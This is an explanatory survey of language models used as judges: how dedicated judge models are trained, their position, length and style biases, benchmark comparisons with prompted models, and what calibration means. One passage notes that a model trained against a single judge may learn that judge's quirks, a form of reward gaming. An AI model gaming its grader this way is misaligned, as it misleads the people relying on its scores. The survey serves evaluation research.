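# Dedicated judge models: calibration, validation and independence from the models they grade

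## What a judge model is and why some are built only to judge

A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or ranks the outputs of other language models. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They use it because many of the tasks people give these models have no answer key. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a travel post is engaging or a summary left out the most important point. Human raters can judge these things, but they are slow. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes for each comparison of two answers, and 10.4 minutes when the answers were close in quality.

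Most judges are general-purpose models given a grading prompt. Developers train a smaller group, called dedicated judges, to evaluate responses rather than to answer users.

### One answer, four ways of judging it

A judge model takes a question, one or more answers and a grading instruction, and returns a score, a label or a preference. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a probability distribution, π(y | x, c, m), where x is the question with its answer or answers, c is the context (such as a scoring guide or a model solution), m is the mode of judging and y is the verdict. The notation shows that the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs, and that changing the instruction can legitimately change the score of an unchanged answer.

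*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an arithmetic problem that shows how much the format matters. Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, so the correct total is $280. Two generators (the models whose output is being judged) answered $295 and $115.

In pointwise judging, the judge receives only the question and the $295 answer and returns a number, from 1 to 10 in the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used. The judge has no second answer for comparison, so the score depends on its internal scale.

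In one pairwise comparison, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had to choose the better of two answers to a math problem, $295 and $115, or call a tie. It picked $295, which is defensible because $295 is closer to the correct answer of $280. But its explanation called $295 correct and stated that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295. When given the problem by itself, GPT-4 got $280.

Reference-guided judging adds a solution to the input, so the judge only has to compare each answer with it. If the solution gives $280, for example, two answers that give other amounts are both plainly wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, presenting the answers to each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and giving it a solution it had produced separately as a reference cut it to 3.

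Rubric-based judging spells out what each score means. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for a correct total with working, 3 for a sound method with a slip, and 1 for a wrong total with no method. The bare "$295" gets a 1. Under a rubric about whether a child could read the answer, it might get a 5. The judge in *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) is built around this format. It takes an instruction, an answer, a rubric for scores 1 to 5 and a reference answer, and produces written feedback followed by a score. Rubrics and references add to the pointwise or pairwise format rather than replace it.

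Pointwise judging requires far fewer judgments at scale. Six models need six scores per question, but they form 15 pairs, or 30 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The two formats can pick different winners, especially when the answers are close in quality. On MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, GPT-4's single scores and pairwise choices agreed on the winner for first-turn answers 97% of the time when ties were excluded, but 70% when they were included. Feng and colleagues later ran the same check on thirteen models. The most consistent was GPT-5-Chat, whose results matched across formats 78% of the time when six models of very different ability had written the answers, and 42% of the time when a single model had written them all.

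### What people use judges for

Judge models are best known for their use in benchmarks. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, has four models label each answer as aligned or misaligned with those rights and rate it from 1 to 9. Judges are also used to choose among many answers generated by a system, so that the user sees only the one with the highest score. A third use is training, where the judge's score becomes the reward that a model learns to increase. *ArGen* (2025), for instance, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to supply the scores during training, then had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the finished model too, because a model trained against one judge may have learned that judge's quirks.

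A judge good enough for a benchmark may be a poor source of training rewards. Benchmarks often compare strong models with weak ones, while selection and training usually involve many similar answers from the same model, which are harder to judge. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdicts were inconsistent when they swapped the order of the two answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge in their test, the rate was 7% on answers from six different models and 25% on answers from a single model.

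### Prompted judges, dedicated judges and reward models

*UDHRBench* uses four models as prompted judges, without changing their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for the task. The same models also wrote the answers they judged. A dedicated judge may take the same inputs and produce the same kind of written verdict, but its developers have trained its weights on examples of evaluation.

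A scalar reward model is related to both. It takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number, with no explanation. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it gives the preferred answer the higher number. Because it scores each answer separately, the order of two answers can't affect the result.

A judge that gives no explanation can be nearly as accurate as one that does. According to the project page for *Auto-J*, an early dedicated judge, Auto-J agreed with the preference labels on its pairwise test 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best scalar reward model and 62.3% for GPT-4. A written explanation gives a person something to check. Checking is necessary because an explanation can be fluent and false, as GPT-4's was in the bookstore case.

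Some models don't fit neatly into one category. Zheng and colleagues also trained a judge from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion weights. They used 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The judge outputs only "A", "B" or "tie". Its training makes it a dedicated judge, but like a reward model, it doesn't explain its verdicts.

### The first dedicated judges

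The MT-Bench paper was the first systematic study of using GPT-4 for grading, which researchers were already doing. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. These results made prompted GPT-4 the default judge.

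Dedicated judges appeared in the same year, mostly as a reaction to that default. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to compare models fine-tuned with different settings. The judge names the better answer or a tie, gives a reason and writes its own reference response. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) presented Auto-J, which evaluates both single answers and pairs. They wrote 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of task to produce its training data. Prometheus let users write their own rubrics.

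The developers gave similar reasons, starting with cheaper and faster grading. Kim and colleagues estimated that grading a modest set of models on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000, whereas the smallest JudgeLM could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors. Another reason was privacy, because using a prompted judge through a company's interface means sending the company every answer to be graded. The developers also wanted fixed versions, because a company can update its model, making last month's scores no longer comparable with this month's. Kim and colleagues complained of "uncontrolled versioning" and Zhu and colleagues of "volatile API model transitions". Finally, developers could try to reduce known biases during training, for example by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

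Of these reasons, privacy is as strong as ever. Cost is weaker, since Feng and colleagues put the cost of 19,500 judgements on a cheap commercial model at under $7. Version control still matters, but fixing the version doesn't guarantee the same verdicts each time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that individual verdicts from two judges changed between repeated runs, even with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The same candidate model still won overall in all ten runs. Both judges ran on one hosted platform, so a judge on an organisation's own machines might be more consistent.

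Kim and colleagues also argued that using a proprietary model as the standard judge undermines neutrality, because a for-profit company then controls what counts as a fair evaluation. Owning a dedicated judge's weights freed users from OpenAI's prices and update schedule, but the judge's standard of quality still came largely from OpenAI's models. Prometheus, JudgeLM and Auto-J all learned from verdicts or feedback that GPT-4 had written, and PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5.

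### Position, length and style

A judge is biased when something other than the quality of an answer affects its verdict. Three such biases recur in this literature. A fourth, in which a judge gives its own outputs higher scores than they deserve, raises separate problems of independence.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. For example, when GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it rated whichever came first as more detailed. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of near-equivalent answers in both orders, and it reached the same verdict 65% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time and favored whichever answer came first 75% of the time. The effect shrinks as the gap in quality grows. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 99%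 of the time.

Recent measurements seem to conflict on whether position bias persists. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls it negligible, with a lean of at most 0.04 across five judges that compared identical answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts for four judges that had to choose one.

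Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a judge must pick a winner and sees each pair in both orders. It picks the first slot both times on a share *a* of pairs, and the second slot both times on a share *b*. Its flip rate is *a* + *b*, but its average lean toward the first slot is only (*a* − *b*)/2. If *a* and *b* are both 12%, the judge flips on 24% of pairs but has no average lean. When the two answers are identical, the judge may also call a tie, which hides any preference that a forced choice would reveal.

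Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of just 0.041 on MT-Bench. On summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which order affected the model's verdict. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in only one. Repeating a test in the same order does not expose the bias, because a judge that always picks the first slot will give the same verdict each time. The usual precaution is to run both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

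Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. One answer about molecular biology, for example, then explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

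Measurements of length bias also depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). Soumik instead wrote pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer (−0.12). Llama and Gemini were also among the 21 judges in the other study. The most likely explanation is that ordinary answers differ in many ways, and those differences mask the effect of length.

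*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) refines the idea with a test of fifteen judges. Obvious filler made judges favor an answer less, but an authoritative-sounding clause with no content made several of them, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, favor it more. Frontier judges were close to neutral. The term "length bias" is therefore slightly misleading, because the bias is toward apparent substance.

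Style bias is a preference for how an answer is presented, such as scoring a recipe higher as a bulleted list than as a paragraph. Soumik compared answers in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and bullets, with plain prose of the same content. On the same −1 to +1 scale, four of five judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, by only 0.10. To check whether readers also find markdown clearer, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two raters is a very small sample, but the gap is large.

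Even a judge free of all three biases would need three separate checks: whether about 80% of its verdicts are right when it gives them a probability of 80%, whether "right" matches what people mean by quality, and whether its verdicts are independent of what it grades. GPT-4 lacked that independence when it repeated the generator's error in grading the bookstore problem, which it could solve alone. A company that grades its own models with its own judge adds a financial interest to this kind of dependence. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others. A judge might, for instance, give perfectly accurate probabilities of agreeing with raters who favour bullet points regardless of quality.

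## How dedicated judges are trained, and whether they judge better

To train a dedicated judge, developers usually start with an open model that already follows instructions, and collect evaluation tasks with reference labels (the verdicts they take as correct). Labels are plentiful because people have voted on many thousands of pairs of chatbot answers, and any maths problem with an answer key yields a labelled pair once a model has produced one right solution and one wrong one. Good written explanations of a verdict are scarce, so developers have a model write them. The main training methods differ in which model writes the explanations and in what developers do with those that end in a wrong verdict.

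The bookstore problem can stand in for a training pair. Suppose answer A gives $295 and answer B gives the correct $280, so the label is B. A model that evaluates this pair four times might write:

1. B is better, because 100 + 90 + 90 = 280.
2. B is better, because A contains an addition error.
3. B is better, because its layout is clearer.
4. A is better, because 100 + 90 + 90 = 295.

Three of the four verdicts are right, but the third rests on a reason that has nothing to do with arithmetic.

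### Copying correct verdicts

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example texts. To get examples for a judge, developers usually ask a teacher model, often a stronger one, to evaluate each pair several times. They then discard every evaluation whose verdict differs from the label, which is called rejection sampling. This leaves evaluations 1 to 3. Training raises log π(y | x), the log-probability that the judge writes a surviving text y given the input x. It doesn't use evaluation 4, so the judge never learns that it is a mistake, and evaluation 3 counts as much as evaluation 1.

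In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters as judges, using Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. They collected public judging datasets, had the teacher redo judgements written by outdated models, and added new judgements on factual questions and on style. They also mixed in general instruction data so that the judges would keep their other abilities. For each judgement, the teacher had to set out in order what the user wanted, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, its reasoning and its verdict.

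An explanation may be hundreds of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), but only one or two of them state the verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a separate loss for the verdict token, max(0, γ − log π(right) + log π(wrong)), which is zero only when the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong verdict by at least the margin γ. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 57.3% to 72.1% for the 7B model and from 70.9% to 73.3% for the 32B model.

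Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained their FARE judges largely without a teacher model, using the judges' own correct evaluations. The current judge evaluated each item in a batch four times. The developers kept one correct evaluation at random and dropped any item the judge never got right. They then fine-tuned the judge on the kept evaluations, easiest items first, and used the updated judge for the next batch. This avoids training a model on reasoning it would not have produced itself, but the judge learns nothing from items it gets wrong all four times.

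FARE also stands out for the size of its training set, which has 2.5 million examples. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues made the rest, partly by inserting errors into correct software calls and partly by sampling answers from 12 generators and grading them against answer keys. The examples cover five tasks, including choosing between two answers, rating one answer, and finding the faulty step in a solution. The two FARE judges have 8 and 20 billion weights, and the larger one starts from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. FARE-20B scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders. The best 70B dedicated judge in the comparison scored 60.0%.

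### Learning from the wrong verdicts as well

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of evaluation 4. It trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, and for a judge those outputs are themselves evaluations. Let evaluation 1 be the winner, y_w, and evaluation 4 the loser, y_l. The loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely than the frozen copy to write evaluation 1 and less likely to write evaluation 4.

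In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the SFR-Judge models this way, in sizes of 8, 12 and 70 billion weights. Llama-3.1-70B, the teacher, evaluated each item 20 times, and the developers built 680,000 preference pairs. In 70% of the pairs, both evaluations include an explanation, as in the bookstore example. Another 15% contain only verdicts, to concentrate the training on the verdict tokens. In the last 15%, the judge reads a correct evaluation and has to reconstruct the answer it describes, with a weaker model's attempt as the loser. The developers also added the ordinary SFT loss on the winner of each pair.

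On seven pairwise benchmarks, the 70B SFR-Judge averaged 84.3% and the 8B version 80.9%, against 76.8% for a prompted GPT-4o. The 8B judge's lead is less solid than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from PreferenceBench, a benchmark from the developers of another judge whose training data resembles SFR-Judge's. The 8B judge scored 94% there and GPT-4o 79%. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.2. For six of the seven benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also ran both answer orders and reported the better run, which raises the score of any judge whose accuracy depends on the order. On rating single answers, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the reference ratings, against 0.68 for the 8B judge and 0.76 for the 70B one.

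### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning needs no example text. The judge in training writes its own evaluations, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then scores each attempt relative to the others on the same item, as (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. In the bookstore example, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the first three texts somewhat more likely and the fourth much less likely. If all four attempts had been right, every score would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the item.

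Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, applied this to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights and to Qwen3-32B. They used only 22,000 pairs of answers, all synthetic. About 5,000 pairs contain a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the other 17,000 answer real user requests that have no answer key. For those requests, the developers produced the worse answer by having a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, so they knew in advance which answer to label as worse. J1 is trained on each pair in both orders and receives a consistency reward only when it judges both correctly. To train a judge of single answers from the same pairs, the developers had it score the two answers separately and rewarded it when the better one got the higher score.

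Training raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 48.3% to 61.9% for the 8B model, from 64.3% to 75.0% for the 70B model and from 77.3% to 80.8% for Qwen3-32B. The trained Qwen3-32B outscored two widely used reasoning models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 (77.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (78.4%), although o3 did better on JudgeBench. The trained models still had position bias. On pairs of right and wrong answers taken from standard benchmarks, swapping the order of the answers changed 17% of the best J1 model's verdicts.

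Developers can also combine training recipes. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-14B. A panel of strong models first evaluated pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, discussed any disagreement and passed unresolved cases to a final judge. One question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours, and both answers were 16 hours. One panellist preferred the second answer for its clarity, another pointed out that both were wrong because shirts dry side by side, and the final judge called a tie.

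Qian and colleagues started with 20,000 pairs and kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the human voter's verdict. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a 14B model to write out the entire discussion itself. They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for the verdict, for speakers who changed their minds with good reason, for discussing only when it helped, and for the right format. The resulting judge, JudgePanel, scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, or 68.0% when it had to be right with the answers in both orders. The best 70B dedicated judge in the comparison scored 65.8% and 54.7%. The baselines don't include Qwen3-14B without this training, so it's hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the training and how much from a newer base model.

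### What the verdict alone leaves untaught

All three recipes count Evaluation 3 as a good example, even though it prefers B for its layout. In maths this does limited harm, because a judge that relies on layout will often pick wrong answers and lose reward. It matters more where the verdict depends on which criterion the judge chooses. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the skill of choosing and weighing criteria from the skill of applying them rigorously. A reward for the verdict gives every token the same credit, so the judge gets no direct information about which skill went wrong.

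Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on human preferences in two ways. The first used reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. The second added the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of each preference. They gave this explanation to a copy of the judge, then trained the judge to match the copy's probabilities for each next token without it. In a story-writing task, for example, the annotator had cared about verifiable facts. The judge gave 83% probability to naming originality as a criterion, while the copy shifted towards words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

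The explanations helped most on subjective tasks. With the best version of the method, the 30B judge was 80.5% accurate on chat, compared with 74.1% with the verdict-only reward, and 79.2% accurate on factuality, compared with 71.8%. On maths, the two judges tied at 95.6% on one benchmark, and the verdict-only judge was more accurate on the other, at 87.4% compared with 84.2%. Tokens that name a criterion contributed disproportionately to the training signal, making up 0.4% of the text but accounting for 11% of the gap between the judge and its informed copy.

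JudgePanel's additional rewards address part of this problem because they depend on the discussion as well as its outcome. Neither method rewards the judge for stating a calibrated probability, which requires separate training.

### The judges of 2023 and what has changed

In the first systematic comparison of dedicated and prompted judges, the dedicated ones did worse. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four early judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) on one another's tests. JudgeLM was right on 82% of its own test pairs, close to GPT-4's 84%. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, was right on 25% of the same pairs when it chose between the answers directly, and on 54% when it scored each answer separately. On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, while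 GPT-4 scored 67%.

The fine-tuned judges did worst on pairs in which the wrong answer looks more polished. Their accuracy on four such sets ranged from 17% to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4's ranged from 64% to 77%. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each model into a "task-specific classifier". As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of model that outputs only a label, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81%, almost the same as JudgeLM.

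That is a fair assessment of those four judges, but later developers changed most of what it criticised. SFR-Judge, FARE and J1 all train on more than one judging format. Current judges usually reason before giving a verdict. DPO and reinforcement learning also penalise bad evaluations, which SFT on correct examples can't do. FARE-20B scores 90.5% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can notice small errors without being misled by style. The base models are also far better than the LLaMA models of 2023.

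General-purpose models prompted to act as judges have improved too. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1-70B had a better average rank than every dedicated judge except JudgePanel. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) trains judges by combining a small set of curated examples with reinforcement learning. Its 32B model was among the judges that ranked below DeepSeek-R1-70B, and it scored 63.7% on JudgeBench, against 67.1% for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

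### Trained judges against their own base models

Comparing a dedicated judge with its own base model, prompted to do the same job, isolates the effect of training. A comparison between a small judge and a famous commercial model also reflects differences in size and age. The figures below come from Xu and colleagues. When2Call tests judgements about software tools, and ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find an error in a maths solution.

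| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4 | 89.9 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B, same base, trained | 64.3 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 70.3 | 92.0 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

Training improved the 20B model on all four tests. The gains are large for tool use and error-finding, where FARE-20B matches GPT-5, and modest for choosing the better of two answers. On that task, a larger model with no judge training scored higher. Whitehouse and colleagues measured a prompted Qwen3-32B at 70.8% on JudgeBench, six points above FARE-20B, under the same requirement that the judge pick the better answer in both orders.

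The benefit also seems to shrink as the base model improves. J1's recipe added an average of 13.6 points to Llama-8B but 3.5 to Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gained only 0.6 points on JudgeBench, though it gained 10.3 on pairs of right and wrong benchmark answers. Yang and colleagues found that their FairJudge models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, agreed with human labels better than general models of similar size.

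Some of the largest gains at small sizes may be partly an artefact of scoring. Zhang and colleagues reported that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 23% on JudgeBench, which is worse than guessing, and CompassJudger-2-7B scored 63%. Qian and colleagues got 58% and 63% for the same models, counting only outputs that contained a readable verdict. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format. Training a judge to format its answers reliably is useful, but it doesn't improve its judgement. With Qian and colleagues' JudgeBench figures, CompassJudger-2's average gain at 7B would be about 6 points instead of 15.

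The best evidence for FARE comes from using it to select answers. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers to each problem and a judge picked one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, FARE-20B came close to the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, and beat SFR-Judge-70B by 14 points. Xu and colleagues also report that it selected significantly better than gpt-oss-20B without judge training, which is the relevant comparison for whether specialised training helps.

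In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve problems in maths, science and other subjects, with FARE-20B supplying the rewards by comparing each answer with a reference. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.3% to 45.2%. The paper's headline gain of 14.1% is relative to training with a string-matching program, which implies an accuracy of about 39.6% with that program. String matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so almost any competent judge should do better. Xu and colleagues didn't try a prompted model as the judge. On a difficult test of the same skill, FARE-20B scored 85.1% and the model it was trained from scored 83.6%, so most of the benefit may come from using a language model rather than from training it to judge.

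Training can also teach a judge to use tools. Xu et al. (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8B judge that runs code to check answers. It picked the best answer from a list about as well as Claude Opus 4, a much larger Anthropic model.

### Safety filters and answer-key checks

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) makes the strongest claim against specialisation, that specialised models are unsuitable as general-purpose judges. Biskupski and Kleber tested five specialised models on custom criteria, such as whether an answer could harm a company's brand. All five scored lower on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model with a basic prompt.

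Only one of the five, Prometheus 2, is a general-purpose judge. The other four are safety filters: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. A safety filter is a classifier that checks text for undesired content and returns a fixed label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", without an explanation. It isn't designed to take new instructions, so its failure on brand harm is weak evidence about judges that are. Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories it was built for, while the ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing.

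Prometheus 2 lost to the baseline on every dataset except the one about personal information. The test required yes-or-no verdicts, whereas Prometheus 2 was trained to give scores and to rely on a reference answer. Its trouble adapting to a different format is still a weakness, one that Huang and colleagues had also found in its predecessor. But a test of one judge from 2024, on 534 items labelled by a single person, can't establish how well FARE or J1 would do.

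In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) argue against specialisation by showing how well small models judge without special training. Phi-4, an open 14B model from Microsoft, agreed with the reference verdicts on 89.6% of 64,824 judgements, using at most ten tokens for each. Qwen3-4B reached 87.8% when it had enough tokens to reason.

The task was easy, however. Phi-4 had the correct answer in front of it and only had to decide whether a solution matched. The two models that wrote the solutions were also correct 95% and 82% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so a judge that passed everything would have scored 89% there. When the same judges rated open-ended conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. *SLMJury* is good evidence that checking answers against a key doesn't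 require a dedicated judge. It doesn't include any dedicated judges, so it can't show whether one would do better on the open-ended part.

### Narrow criteria and current models

Specialisation has its clearest advantage when a developer wants a particular distinction drawn in a particular way. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination, criminality and whether a text sounds AI-written. For every labelled answer, another model wrote a near-copy that should get the opposite label, and a third model checked it. Each judge learned both to label single answers and to choose between the original and the copy, to isolate the difference that decided the label.

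The trained judges averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 scored 76.1 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 78.6. Part of the gap with GPT 5.6 comes from its score of 35.9 on the criterion of sounding AI-written. Without that criterion, the trained judges averaged 93.6 and GPT 5.6 averaged 84.1. GPT 5.6 did slightly better than the trained judges on one criterion, whether a software call has the right parameters.

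These test items came from the same datasets as the training items, and the commercial models saw no examples. The trained judges had therefore learned where the line between "yes" and "no" falls in these datasets, while GPT 5.6 had to infer it from a description. A company with a fixed policy to enforce needs a judge that has learned that policy's line, but this result doesn't show that the 8B judge would outperform GPT 5.6 on a criterion it had never seen.

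On broad judging tasks, the best prompted general models match or slightly beat dedicated judges. Hong and colleagues' best 30B judge averaged 82.5% over two benchmarks, while Claude Sonnet 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, scored 84.5% with a prompt alone. Newer open models do as well on older tests as dedicated judges did a year earlier. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), general models such as Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.6-27B scored roughly 91% to 94% on RewardBench, a standard set of about 3,000 answer pairs. The best J1 judge scored 93.6% on it in 2025. A dedicated judge may still be cheaper to run, but in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues ask whether it can keep up with newer generators.

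Neither kind of judge has made much progress on cases where the right verdict is in doubt. The general models in *JudgeProfile* matched human preferences in only about 66% to 71% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) reports a similar split within one test of judging correctness, where GLM-5.3, a recent open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both right about 97% of the time overall, but 62% and 70% of the time, respectively, on items classed as ambiguous.

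## What calibration means for a judge

A judge that is much less accurate on ambiguous items than on clear ones would be more useful if its output showed which verdicts to doubt. Developers can get a probability for each verdict in three ways. They can ask the judge to state one (stated confidence), run it several times and take the share of runs that reach the same verdict (vote-based confidence), or read the probability it gave to the verdict token, "A" or "B" (token confidence). These probabilities can differ for the same verdict. Kim and Kang point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. A judge that has just written three paragraphs in favour of B is likely to put nearly all its probability on "B", even if the comparison was close.

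A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its verdicts are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Checking this requires first deciding what counts as "right".

### A correct verdict and a popular one

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and reports 0.8 for B. This could mean that B has an 80% chance of being the better answer, or that 80% of people would choose B. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the second target as

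p\*(x) = Pr[B ≻ A | x, h], with h drawn at random from p(h)

Here x is the question with its two answers, h is a human rater, p(h) is the population of raters, and B ≻ A means the rater prefers B to A.

The share of raters who choose an answer can differ greatly from the probability that it is correct. If 60% of raters choose the bookstore answer of $295 because it has the nicer layout, its share is 0.6 and its probability of being correct is 0. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes the opposite case. If many raters answer independently and their mistakes are random, an answer that 60% of them choose is almost certainly correct, so 0.6 is far too low an estimate of that probability. This doesn't hold when the raters share a misconception.

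Suppose two openings for a wedding speech, one funny and one sentimental, split raters exactly 50/50. A judge that knows these raters well can be certain of the split and correctly report the share who prefer each opening as 0.5. But there is no majority to predict, and no answer key to settle which opening is correct. Developers could still produce a label by taking the majority vote of eleven raters, but that label would be random, and a second panel would reverse it half the time. On average, no judge can be right about such labels more than half the time.

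When raters split 80/20 between two answers, the probability a judge should report depends on where the label comes from. A single random rater picks the popular answer 80% of the time, while a majority of eleven random raters picks it about 99% of the time. A judge that reports 0.8 for the popular answer is therefore calibrated if the label comes from one rater, but badly underconfident if it comes from the majority of eleven.

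A judge that reports 0.5 when comparing two speeches may know that people are evenly split. A judge that reports 0.5 for two proofs may be unable to tell which is valid, even though every expert would pick the same one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and notes that standard calibration metrics treat the two alike. The difference matters to users because a stronger judge could settle the question about the proofs but not the one about the speeches. To show which case applies, a judge would need to report a second number, such as its confidence in its estimate of the share of people who would pick each option.

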